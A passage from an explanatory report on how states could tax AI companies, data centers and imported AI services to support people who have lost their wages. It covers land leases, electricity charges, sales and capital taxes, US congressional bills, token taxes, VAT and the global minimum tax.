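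The regional corporations must share 70% of their income from timber and minerals with one another, so regions without oil receive some of the income from regions that have it. Dividends still vary greatly, and several corporations lost large sums in their early years. Children born after the settlement received shares only through inheritance, gifts or a shareholder vote to issue more. The arrangement has kept the land in Native hands much better than allotment did. It would suit a redundant population best if newborns received shares automatically.

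Restrictions on selling land can make it harder to borrow against and harder to use. A bank that cannot foreclose on a family's land has little reason to accept it as security, so the family has trouble borrowing for a well or a roof. On reservations, allotments still in trust have often passed to dozens or even hundreds of heirs, who must agree before anyone can use the land.

Land grants can also tie people to a place. Mexican villagers who had received land from the state used to risk losing it if they stopped farming it. From 1993 the government issued certificates that removed this risk. Alain de Janvry and colleagues compared villages that received them at different times and found that families with certificates were 28% more likely to have a member who migrated. The area farmed hardly changed. Land policy for a population without wages should therefore protect ownership without requiring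 people to stay and farm.

Other countries restrict who may own land. The Philippine constitution bars foreigners from owning it, but since 2025 foreign investors have been able to lease it for up to 99 years. In Fiji, indigenous groups own nearly nine-tenths of the land and cannot sell it to private buyers, so a public board leases it out for them. Thousands of farming families of Indian descent had to leave when many 30-year farm leases began to expire in the late 1990s. A ban on foreign ownership does not stop a domestic billionaire from buying up farmland, and a foreign company can often get around it through a local partner. Limiting long leases and large holdings, regardless of nationality, would protect residents more reliably.

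### Leasing land to data centers

A government that owns a site an AI company wants can sell it or lease it. At an interest rate of 5%, a sale for $20 million is worth about as much as a rent of $1 million a year. If demand for sites then raises the market rent to $5 million a year, the government collects the increase only if it leased the site with regular rent reviews. However, a government that leases also bears the loss if the company leaves. The case for leasing is stronger when the population has no other way to share in the growth of AI, and when a future government might spend the proceeds of a sale in one year.

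A long lease paid for in advance is much like a sale. Hong Kong's government owns nearly all the land and leases it out, mostly for large upfront payments. This income fell from about HK$143 billion in 2021–22 to about HK$20 billion two years later, when the property market slumped. Yearly rent would be a safer way to fund pensions.

A company about to spend billions on a building will want protection from sudden rent increases, so both sides gain from fixing the rent formula in advance. The government's bargaining position is strongest once the building stands, but this advantage fades as the AI chips inside lose value. Trammell cites an estimate that chips lose 30% of their value each year, which leaves about a sixth after five years. The company then has to decide whether to put new chips in the same building or in another country.

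The scarce resource at a site is often electricity rather than land. If a data center can get power for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour at one site and 6 cents at the best alternative, and the sites are otherwise equal, the government can charge up to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour before the company would prefer the alternative. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a 2-cent charge raises about $175 million a year. In a country of 10 million people, that is about $17.50 per person. Raising $500 per person would take about 29 such data centers, each at a site with the same 2-cent advantage over foreign alternatives.

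*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a charge on electricity is easy to administer because meters already measure what a data center uses. The same paper notes that more efficient chips and algorithms would reduce the burden of such a tax. They could also reduce the revenue. A good grid connection can command a premium only while connections are scarce, so the advantage disappears if other countries build enough power stations and lines.

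Before it collects anything for the public, a government has to make sure that residents are not subsidizing the data center. If a utility builds a power station for a data center that leaves after five years, households pay for the station through their bills. In 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centers served by one utility to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists electricity taxes, water fees and facility fees among the options for American governments, although some local governments would need their state's permission. Many states currently attract data centers with tax exemptions instead, including on the equipment inside them.

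Local opposition has given communities some bargaining power. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. The same month, Madison, Wisconsin, halted new data centers for a year while it wrote rules for them.

Refusal works less well when different authorities control the land, water and electricity a data center needs. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center that would have used the city's water. The surrounding county had already agreed to sell the developer the land. The developer switched to a design that needs far less water, and state regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December.

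## Can a state tax the AI companies and data centers on its territory?

A charge on a site or its electricity can raise no more than the extra value a company gets from that site over the next-best one. To collect more, a state has to tax the companies' profits, their sales or their AI capital, meaning the chips, data centers, models and robots that produce income in place of workers. Which of these it should tax depends partly on who uses the machines' output. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems use most of the output themselves, for example to build more AI.

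### Taxing purchases instead of wages

Revenue from wage taxes shrinks along with the labor share. If a government chooses the tax rate that raises the most money, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that it collects

Revenue / output = s / (1 + h × s)

where s is the labor share and h measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With h = 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when labor earns 60% of income, and less than 10% when labor earns 10%.

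In the first stage they would mainly tax what people buy. Suppose ten people live on the output of machines that one of them owns. The owner spends $910 a year and the other nine spend $10 each. The government adds a 100% sales tax, collects $1,000, and pays each person $100. The owner now spends $1,010 and gets goods worth $505 before tax, while each of the others spends $110 and gets goods worth $55. At a rate of 900%, the owner would get goods worth $181 and the others $91 each.

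The owner has no reason to save less, because the tax takes the same share of a purchase whether he makes it this year or in 20 years. A tax on investment income discourages saving, because it reduces what he can buy later but not what he can buy today. At a return of 10%, $100 grows to $673 in 20 years. If the state takes half of each year's return, it grows to $265, which is 61% less.

In an economy without wages, a constant sales tax works like a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 100% sales tax has the same effect as taking half of everyone's wealth on the day the tax starts. An explicit levy of that size would look like expropriation, and investors would fear another.

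Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a sales tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. At rates of several hundred percent, people would avoid the tax by smuggling, buying from friends or making things at home. Once the sales tax can go no higher, a modest tax on capital income becomes worthwhile. The first dollars it moves from rich to poor do a lot of good, and a low rate discourages little saving.

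The argument also assumes that the owners shop in the country that taxes them. This is roughly true of a home state. But if an American company builds a data center in Kenya, most of its shareholders shop in America, so a Kenyan sales tax would fall mainly on Kenyans. A host state therefore has to tax the company or its machines, where the income arises.

### Rents and normal returns

The normal return is the minimum investors need to make an investment. Economists call any income above that rent, whether it comes from land, a monopoly or a dataset nobody else can copy. A tax on rent alone does not discourage investment the way a tax on the normal return does, because the investment is still worth making after the tax.

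One way to tax only the rent is to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once and then tax everything it brings in. Suppose the normal return is 10%, the tax rate is 21%, and a company spends $100 million on chips. The deduction cuts its tax by $21 million. If the chips bring in $110 million a year later, the company pays $23.1 million, which is the $21 million with 10% interest, so the state has gained nothing. If they bring in $150 million, the company pays $31.5 million and the state gains $8.4 million, or 21% of the $40 million rent. Even at a 90% rate, the company would keep $4 million of that rent, so the investment would still be worth making.

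This works only if companies cannot also deduct interest. If the company in the example borrowed the $100 million at 10%, an interest deduction would save it another $2.1 million, and the state would lose that much on a project that barely breaks even. Korinek and Lockwood note that current US rules can produce this kind of subsidy, because companies can write off many investments early and deduct interest too.

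Rent is also hard to tell from luck. Suppose ten AI startups each raise $100 million, nine fail, and the tenth returns $1.1 billion. The winner seems to have made an enormous rent, but investors as a group earned only 10%. If they had expected a 90% tax on the winner's gains and no refund for the losers, they would not have funded any of the ten. A state that taxes rent therefore has to share losses as well as gains, which means paying refunds to failed AI companies, and voters might not like that.

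### The harvesting rule

In the second stage, a sales tax fails even at home because most output never becomes consumer goods or services. AI systems might be pursuing their own goals, or a few owners might have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income. The state then has to tax capital directly, including its normal return, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a tree that is still growing.

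Suppose AI capital K grows by a factor G each year, after whatever the AI systems spend on themselves. The state takes a share t, which people consume, and the rest keeps growing:

People's consumption = t × G × K

Next year's capital = (1 − t) × G × K

To find the best rate, Korinek and Lockwood assume that people value a 1% rise in consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. They also assume that people value next year's well-being at β times this year's, where β is the discount factor. The rule then follows from comparing what a small increase x in the tax rate gains and costs:

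1. For a given stock of capital, the increase raises consumption by a fraction x/t every year. Adding up all years, with year n weighted by βⁿ, the gain is (x/t) × 1/(1 − β).
2. Each year's harvest also leaves less capital to grow. After n years, capital is smaller by a fraction n × x/(1 − t), and consumption falls with it. Over all years, the loss is x/(1 − t) × β/(1 − β)².
3. At the best rate the gain equals the loss, so (1 − t)/t = β/(1 − β), which gives

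t = 1 − β

With a common estimate of β = 0.96, the rate is 4% of the whole stock of capital, including the year's growth. If 100 units of capital grow to 120, the state takes 4.8 units, or 24% of the growth.

Under these assumptions, the best rate does not depend on the growth rate, g. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and so less in need of today's saving, and the two effects cancel. If people care more about keeping consumption even from year to year, the best rate rises with growth. With one standard set of parameter values and growth of 20%, it is about 11%.

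The 4% figure doesn't account for the minimum people need to survive. Suppose there is $50,000 of AI capital per person and it grows 20% a year. A 4% harvest yields $2,400 each in the first year, or less than $7 a day. That amount would take six years to reach the $15 a day that the cleaner in the opening example needed. People without wages or savings could not wait that long, so the state would have to start with a higher rate or borrow against later harvests.

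The model also has a single government and capital that cannot leave. If capital can move to other countries, a state may not be able to collect even 4%.

### The case for progressive taxes

A flat tax can cover everyone's living costs and still let wealth concentrate. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows 12% a year after tax while the other grows 8%, the first will be about six times as large after 50 years. The richest families tend to save more and have access to better investments, so Trammell and Patel expect such gaps to keep widening under full automation. They therefore propose taxing larger fortunes at higher rates.

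They accept that this could slow growth. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so a lower saving rate does not slow it permanently. In a fully automated economy, growth would come largely from building more machines, so a tax that reduces saving would lower the growth rate itself. To limit the damage, they suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily and subsidizing small ones. About half of the money people leave to their heirs is left only because they died sooner than they had planned for, so taxing it should discourage less saving.

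Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat sales tax would be more efficient, but they doubt that a government can commit to one rate. Wealthy people who expect a lower rate later can put off their spending. They also want ownership to stay widespread because ownership brings political power. Someone who only needs enough to live on might prefer the tax that keeps the economy growing fastest, but that choice is safe only if the owners cannot later use their wealth to have the tax repealed.

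### How quickly capital can leave

Any of these taxes on capital can drive investment abroad. Trammell and Patel show how quickly this could happen even if nobody moves a single machine. Suppose an investor has $100 billion of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the old capital where it is but puts all new investment, from the returns on both halves, into the other country. If the yearly return is r, then after n years the low-tax country has

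200 × (1 + r)ⁿ − 100

billion dollars of capital. It has twice as much as the high-tax country when (1 + r)ⁿ = 1.5. At a return of 5%, this takes about 8 years. At 100%, it takes about 7 months.

This calculation assumes that the old capital keeps its value, but AI chips do not. Suppose all of it loses 30% of its value a year, the estimate for chips in the discussion of data center leases, and the investor earns an ordinary 5% return after replacing what wears out. After one year the total is $210 billion, with $70 billion left in the high-tax country and twice as much, $140 billion, in the other.

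Automation would also remove one of the main things that now tie capital to a place, which is companies' need to build where skilled engineers live. A fully automated factory could run in an empty desert. Trammell and Patel add that some capital might eventually operate in space or international waters, outside any country's jurisdiction.

They conclude that capital taxes will need strong international coordination, which they expect to become harder to achieve. Most of today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can punish them at little cost. If growth depended mainly on attracting capital, a haven could become richer than the countries trying to punish it.

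A return of 100% would require machines that can copy themselves within a year, and no machines in 2026 come close to doing that. New data centers still need power stations, transformers and grid connections, which can take years to build. Until those delays shrink, a state that already has the power and the buildings can raise its taxes somewhat before much investment leaves.

### When a company has already built

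A host state's bargaining position improves once a company has spent money it cannot recover. Before construction, the company can compare taxes in several countries. Afterward, it will keep operating as long as the site earns more than it costs to run, even if it never recovers the construction cost. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Chile raised taxes on its American-owned copper mines over several decades and nationalized them in 1971. The owners could not move the ore, and a mine can produce for generations.

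A state has much less leverage over a data center. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a building with its cooling and power equipment, and $700 million on chips. If the tax becomes too high, the company can ship the chips abroad, but it can't move the $300 million building and equipment. After five years, the chips are worth about $118 million and the building, if it loses 5% of its value a year, about $232 million. If another country has an equally good site and otherwise equal taxes, the state can then extract at most about $232 million over the building's remaining life, because the company could replace the building abroad for that amount.

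The state can demand a higher tax if moving would take the company a long time. If a grid connection elsewhere takes four years, the company may accept the higher tax for that long rather than lose its customers. The state can also demand more if export controls prevent the company from shipping its chips out. It has the least power over a company that has spare capacity in its data centers in several countries and can shift its computing between them overnight.

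Using this power can make later investment harder to attract. Korinek and Lockwood warn against mistaking the return on past investment for rent. A tax on the income from a finished building won't make the building disappear, but later investors will notice the tax. They may stay away, or insist on a contract that fixes their taxes for decades and lets a foreign tribunal settle disputes. A surprise tax is therefore most tempting to a government that expects no further investment or expects to lose the next election.

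A state can avoid surprising companies by charging them before they build. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses a proposal for countries to cap the total amount of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds to citizens. Companies would know the price before they committed any money, and the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on finished machines. But the proposal depends on countries agreeing on the cap. A country that sold permits on its own would compete with others that gave them away.

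### Tax holidays

Many governments offer data centers lower taxes. In its 2026 budget, India promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers around the world from Indian data centers. Sales to Indian customers have to go through an Indian reseller. If the data center belongs to a related company, India accepts a taxable profit of 15% of the data center's costs. A data center that costs $100 million a year to run would then have a taxable profit of $15 million and owe just under $4 million at a tax rate of about 25%, no matter how much its foreign parent earns from the AI that runs there.

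The offer makes sense as a way to win investment that could easily go elsewhere. Suppose a company's model earns $40 million a year above the normal return wherever it runs. If India taxes that rent and Malaysia does not, the company will run the model in Malaysia. A tax on rent does no harm in a closed economy, but a single host state can collect only the rent that depends on its territory, such as the savings from cheap power. The company's home state can collect more of the rent, since it can tax the whole company and the shareholders who live there. The United States also taxes its citizens who live abroad.

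The length of India's tax holiday is harder to justify. Many data centers would recover their costs long before 2047, and by then AI might have taken over much of the work that Indians now do for foreign clients. In that case, India would have promised not to tax the income that replaced those workers' wages. A holiday that ended once a company had earned a normal return would protect India better, though it would be less attractive to companies than a rival's unconditional offer.

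In the United States, the AI boom contributes little to the federal budget. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft paid an effective rate of 2.4% and Alphabet 7.9%, compared with the official rate of 21%. Part of the $75 billion is probably postponed tax, since a company that deducts the full cost of its equipment immediately has less to deduct later. But a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing the tax.

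### Bills in the US Congress

Several members of Congress proposed new taxes on AI in 2026. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies that would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as house building, child care and elder care. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) and 3% of its AI revenue while unemployment is 5% or lower. The rates would rise with unemployment.

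These rates would raise too little to support many people. If taxable AI sales were $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per American. The bill relies on higher rates to raise more when people need it, but the unemployment rate is an unreliable trigger. It counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall while employers cut jobs, as it did in November 2026. If AI made millions of people give up looking for work, the tax could stay at its lowest rate. The share of adults with a job, or labor's share of national income, would be a better trigger.

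Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would set up a trust fund for workers. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the largest technology companies would pay three new taxes, on digital advertising revenue, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits". The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time. Kelly would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. The higher benefits would help someone between jobs, but they would end after six months even for someone whose work no longer has a market.

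The tax on excess profits is close to the rent tax that economists favor, though it would raise nothing from companies that make losses. The other two taxes would raise money from the start, but they would also fall on companies that earn no rent.

Other proposals focus on data centers. Rep. Andrea Salinas would charge large ones 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that she expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about $5 per American. Sen. Ron Wyden would tax data centers' revenue. A separate Wyden bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

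None of these proposals has become law. PolicySoup's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* lists Casar's bill as before two House committees, and Kelly's had no co-sponsors when he introduced it in September. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Objections to the bills

Critics say that taxes on revenue would stop companies from building. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Wyden's tax could exceed 100% of a data center's profit because it ignores costs. At a 3% rate, a data center with $100 million in revenue and $98 million in costs would owe $3 million, more than its $2 million profit. This is a serious problem for a business with thin margins, but one that keeps $40 million of its $100 million in revenue would lose only 7.5% of its profit. If every data center in the country pays the same tax, operators can also pass much of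 it on to their customers. That is harder if customers can easily switch to data centers abroad, so the objection is stronger for a small country than for the United States.

In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when people buy them for themselves, as with a value-added tax. They would exempt businesses because a tax on business use changes how companies produce. If a hospital pays tax on the AI that reads its scans, for example, it may choose a worse, untaxed method. Casar sees some of this change as a benefit, because the current tax code already favors machines over workers. While people can still find other work, a tax that slows replacement may help them. Once AI is far cheaper than people, a charge of 2 or 3% would not save their jobs, for the same reason that a moderate import duty would not.

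Defining AI would be difficult too. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors simple taxes with few exemptions, notes that a bill by Sen. Mark Warner uses a threshold of 20% AI without explaining how to measure it. Wyden would exempt "small" data centers and "internet infrastructure" but does not define either. Suppose a data center uses 25% of its computing for AI and the rest for email and video. The tax office would have to decide whether a spam filter counts as AI, and the owner might avoid the tax by moving some of the AI work to another building.

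Casar's rule for open-weight models is especially hard to apply. A company that runs such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. But a company can save on staff by not hiring, and a tax inspector cannot easily prove that it would have hired ten more people without AI. A tax on computing hardware or electricity avoids this problem, though it also applies to uses that replace nobody.

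### Taxing software or hardware

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) gives another reason to tax hardware. In its model, production needs both AI software and physical machines such as chips and robots. Companies can copy software almost without limit, so once AI can do all essential work, machines become the scarce input and nearly all income goes to their owners. If software's share of income fell from 20% to 1% and the machines' share rose from 30% to 95%, a 10% tax on software income would raise 0.1% of national income instead of 2%, while the same tax on machine income would raise 9.5% instead of 3%.

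The paper therefore ranks a token tax as the least effective of the policies it compares over the long run, though the tax could reduce inequality at first because few people own AI companies. Among taxes, it favors a capital tax that funds a basic income. The result applies less clearly to Casar's bill than it seems to, because the price of tokens also has to cover the chips that produced them, so a tax on a company's token revenue reaches some of the hardware's income as well.

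The basic income would have to grow with capital income. If a government sets the payment at 20% of average income and then never raises it while incomes grow 10% a year, it will be worth 3% of average income after 20 years. It might still buy the same goods, but not land or anything else whose price rises with other people's incomes.

The paper finds that sales taxes reduce inequality less than capital taxes do, but Korinek and Lockwood favor sales taxes in the first stage. Part of the disagreement is about how to treat saving. An owner with $1 billion who spends $2 million a year before tax would pay only $1 million a year under a 50% sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood would expect the state to collect the rest when the owner or his heirs spend the fortune. If they never spend it, or if they move abroad first, only a tax on capital would collect anything from it.

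The paper measures success by inequality among a country's residents, which can mislead a host state. In the paper's model, this inequality can fall when foreigners own more of the machines, because the richest incomes go to people who live elsewhere, even though the residents may all be poorer. A host state would do better to judge a tax by how much it raises per resident, after accounting for the investment it drives away. The paper cannot estimate this because it does not model how companies choose where to invest.

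## Can a state that only buys AI from abroad tax it?

A state that only buys AI from abroad can tax the payment, the customer, or whatever the customer makes with the AI. It cannot tax the data center, as a host state can, because the data center is in another country. Its residents send questions there and pay by card or bank transfer.

### Why profit taxes miss a remote supplier

Under most tax treaties, a state can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office, factory or other fixed place of business there. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces this system to model treaties the League of Nations produced in 1928, when a company could hardly do much business in a country without being physically present there.

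Suppose an AI company with no staff in Kenya sells $100 million of subscriptions there each year and makes a $40 million profit on them. Kenya can't tax any of that profit. If the company opens a sales office in Nairobi, it can treat the office as a contractor and pay it 5% more than its costs. An office that costs $2 million a year to run then has a taxable profit of $100,000 and owes $30,000 at Kenya's 30% rate.

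Large digital companies already pay most of their tax in their home countries. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that a country could lose its automatable jobs to foreign AI and have no comparable way to tax the developers, just when it needs money for welfare.

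### Trade has helped poor countries tax capital

Before AI, opening to trade often made profits easier to tax. In *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2022) collected data on 155 countries and divided the taxes each government raised from capital by the country's total capital income. In rich countries, this effective rate fell from 36–38% in the decades after the Second World War to about 30% in 2018. In developing countries, it rose from about 10% in the 1990s to 20% in 2018. China's rate rose from 5% to 27%, Brazil's from 10% to 26% and Mexico's from 5% to 10%.

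Bachas and colleagues attribute 18 to 41% of the rise in developing countries to trade liberalization. Trade moved business from small informal firms to corporations, whose share of output in these countries grew from 55% to 65% between 1995 and 2018. A tax inspector can check one company with audited accounts more easily than 500 market stalls. Governments also cut their official corporate tax rates as they opened to trade, but in developing countries better collection outweighed the cuts. Several methods support the finding, including a comparison of seven large countries before and after they opened their markets and a study of individual firms in Rwanda.

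This worked because trade made companies grow inside the country. Online AI services could shrink them instead. If a foreign agent takes over the work of a Nairobi accounting firm with 200 employees, Kenya loses a visible taxpayer, and the profit goes to a company it cannot tax. Part of the effect might survive, since a local exporter that grows by using AI still pays tax at home, and online payments leave better records than cash. The effect of trade was stronger in populous countries and in those that restricted capital flows, so a small importing state that lets capital move freely has the least reason to count on it.

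### Taxing sales and payments

Value-added tax (VAT) is the easiest tax to apply to foreign AI. The supplier registers with the tax office and adds, say, 16% to each household's bill, as a local shop would. CFS's *Key Issues in UNFCITC Protocol I* (2025), a briefing from the University of Nairobi, notes that VAT systems already cover services from abroad and have rules on where a sale takes place and which sellers must register.

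A business can normally deduct the VAT on the AI it buys, but it charges VAT on what it sells. If an accounting firm uses a foreign agent and bills households $100,000, a 16% VAT raises $16,000 whether people or machines did the work. VAT therefore taxes AI's contribution to everything residents buy without anyone having to measure it. But if AI cuts the accounting bill to $40,000, the state collects only $6,400 unless households spend their savings on other taxed goods. Residents also bear most of the VAT, so it mainly moves money among them.

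A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue a company earns from local users, even if the company makes no profit. Britain introduced one at 2% in 2020 for search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so a subscription to an AI bookkeeper would probably fall outside it. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax in 2021 and replaced it at the end of 2024 with a broader one that amounts to 3% of revenue.

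A withholding tax makes the local customer hold back part of a payment. At a 10% rate, a bank that owes a foreign AI company $1 million sends it $900,000 and pays the tax office $100,000. The tax office does not need the foreign company's cooperation, and it can pressure the bank by refusing to let it deduct the expense if it doesn't withhold the tax. It can't pressure households this way, so card companies would have to withhold the tax for them.

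A withholding tax, like Wyden's proposed tax on data center revenue, does not deduct costs, so a 10% rate would take twice the profit of a company with a 5% profit margin.

Tax treaties often limit a country's power to withhold tax from payments for foreign services. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, an analysis from the International Centre for Tax and Development, finds that treaties cover 81% of the world's services imports but only 11% of low-income countries' imports of services. The poorest countries therefore have the most legal freedom to tax payments for AI.

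### How a token tax would work

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax designed for AI. It would work like this:

1. The tax applies to the tokens that a model processes when people use it. Training is not taxable. The revenue goes to the country where the user is billed, wherever the data center is.
2. The AI company owes a percentage of its charge for the tokens. At 10%, it pays 10 cents on a $1 charge. Companies with revenue below a threshold owe nothing.
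3. Only final consumption counts. AI that one business sells to another is exempt, in line with Korinek and Lockwood's advice on taxing AI while people are still the main consumers.
4. The cloud company that runs the model counts the tokens, works out the tax and reports it to the government.
5. The cloud company first checks the AI company's token count against its own records. If it cannot confirm the count, it charges for the average number of tokens that this kind of model uses, with separate averages for different languages. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its output.

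The averages are similar to Norway's official oil price, which the state uses to tax companies instead of the price they report. An AI company can understate its use by dividing the same text into tokens differently, secretly running a different model from the one it names, or leaving out hidden reasoning, which a model generates before it answers and the user never sees. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet check reliably for the first two. For now a state would need to check for the third, which requires companies to reveal what they regard as trade secrets.

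An importing state would have particular trouble with the fourth step. The cloud company is probably also abroad, and may be the AI company itself, in which case no independent party is counting the tokens. A tax office in Accra cannot send inspectors to a server in Virginia. But it could compare the AI company's declared sales with payments that local banks record, which is enough for a percentage tax because that requires no token count.

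Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing the arithmetic operations a computer performs. If a company halves the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half while the number of tokens stays the same. That supports a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, which also falls by half if the company halves its price. A fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 1% of a $10 price but 50% of a 20-cent price.

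The exemption for businesses leaves much of the AI that replaces workers untaxed. A family would pay tax on its child's AI tutor, while an accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI agents would pay none. The state also has to decide who made the final sale. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax could apply to the developer, the company that deploys the AI, or the owner of the data center, and for a Kenyan tutoring app these might be three different companies.

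### Avoiding the tax

A state might drop the exemption to raise more money, but businesses have better ways to avoid the tax than households do. A firm that spends $1 million a year on foreign AI and faces a 10% tax would switch to an open-weight model on its own computers if that cost less than $1.1 million. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that can verify how the chips are used. An importing state could more simply tax the chips at customs or the electricity they use. A switch to an open-weight model may not hurt the country, though. The country has to import the chips and the state loses $100,000 in tax, but the firm stops sending $1 million a year abroad, and such payments drain income in Levy Yeyati's model.

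Foreign accounts are harder to tax. A Ghanaian bank that belongs to a London group can use the group's AI account, so its tokens are billed in Britain. Ghana could tax what the London office charges the bank for AI, but the group can include that cost in a general management fee. A household could pay with a foreign card and disguise its location, though few would go to that trouble to save a dollar or two a month.

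A token tax misses the AI used to make imported goods. If AI makes up 20% of a furniture maker's costs, as in the earlier example, a 50% tax on business use raises those costs by 10%, while a foreign rival doesn't pay the tax. To charge imports an equivalent tax, customs officers would have to know how much AI went into each chair. VAT avoids this problem because it applies to the chair's whole price, whether the chair was made at home or abroad.

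### What the tax would raise

A country of 50 million people with a GDP of $250 billion has a GDP of $5,000 per person. If it spends 2% of GDP on foreign AI, that is $100 per person, and a 10% tax on all of it raises $10 per person a year. If businesses buy four-fifths of the AI and are exempt, the tax raises $2 per person.

A basic payment of $1 a day costs $365 per person a year. A 10% tax on foreign AI would cover that only if the country spent $3,650 per person on it, which is 73% of GDP. At a 50% rate, the country would have to spend $730 per person, or about 15% of GDP, and keep spending that much despite the tax. The cleaner in the opening example needed $15 a day, or $5,475 a year, which is more than the country's GDP per person.

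An extra percentage point of VAT would raise more than the 10% tax on AI. If residents consume $4,000 each and the state collects VAT on only half of that, the extra point raises $20 per person. A special tax on AI is therefore worthwhile mainly if it makes foreigners pay.

### Who really pays

Whether foreigners pay the tax depends on how much competition the supplier faces. Suppose an AI tutor costs $18 a month to run for each family. If many companies offer equally good tutors, competition holds the price at $18. A tax of 10% of revenue raises it to $20, because the companies still need $18 after tax. Families pay the whole tax, and those who could barely afford the tutor at $18 give it up.

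A company without rivals would bear part of the tax, as the supplier of the AI bookkeeper did when it raised its price by only $5 in response to a $10 import duty. If the tutor cost such a company nothing to run, the company would bear all of a percentage tax. The price that earned it the most revenue before a 10% tax would still earn it the most afterward, so it would have no reason to raise the price.

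After Britain introduced its digital services tax in 2020, Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its British sellers' fees by 2%. This suggests that customers paid the tax, though the companies might have raised their prices anyway.

AI probably falls between the two examples. Several companies sell similar chatbots, so customers would end up paying much of any tax on them. A hospital that has built its records around one company's agents cannot switch easily, so that company is more likely to be earning a rent that the state can tax.

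### American retaliation

A tax that foreign companies have to pay gives their government a reason to object. In June 2025, Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. A year later, he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals. More than a dozen countries had imposed such taxes by then.

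The US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, but he can impose tariffs under other laws. Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026) describes tariffs of 10 to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies, which the US government justified by those economies' rules on forced labor. Section 301 covers any foreign practice that the United States finds "unjustifiable, unreasonable, or discriminatory", and American officials have described digital services taxes in similar terms for years.

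The country in the revenue example raises $500 million if it taxes all its AI at 10%. If it also sells $5 billion of goods a year to the United States, a 100% tariff that stopped half of those sales would cost its exporters $2.5 billion in revenue, five times what the tax raises. A country that sells little to the United States would lose less from a tariff. VAT is safer for both kinds of country because it treats local and foreign suppliers alike, although the Trump administration has complained about VAT too.

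### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a two-part tax reform through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The second part, called Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15% for corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on the profit it books in a country, that country can collect the difference. If it does not, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

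The last two rules no longer apply to American groups. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to exempt them, on the stated grounds that US law already taxes their profits enough. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) traces the exemption to a G7 deal of June 2025. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* notes that American groups still owe the top-up tax in countries where they book low-taxed profits.

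This helps places where companies book profits rather than where their customers live. According to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026), Ireland expects €5 billion from the higher rate in 2027, or about €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year in the longer term. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. A country that only buys AI would gain almost nothing even without the American exemption, because its suppliers have no operations and book no profit there.

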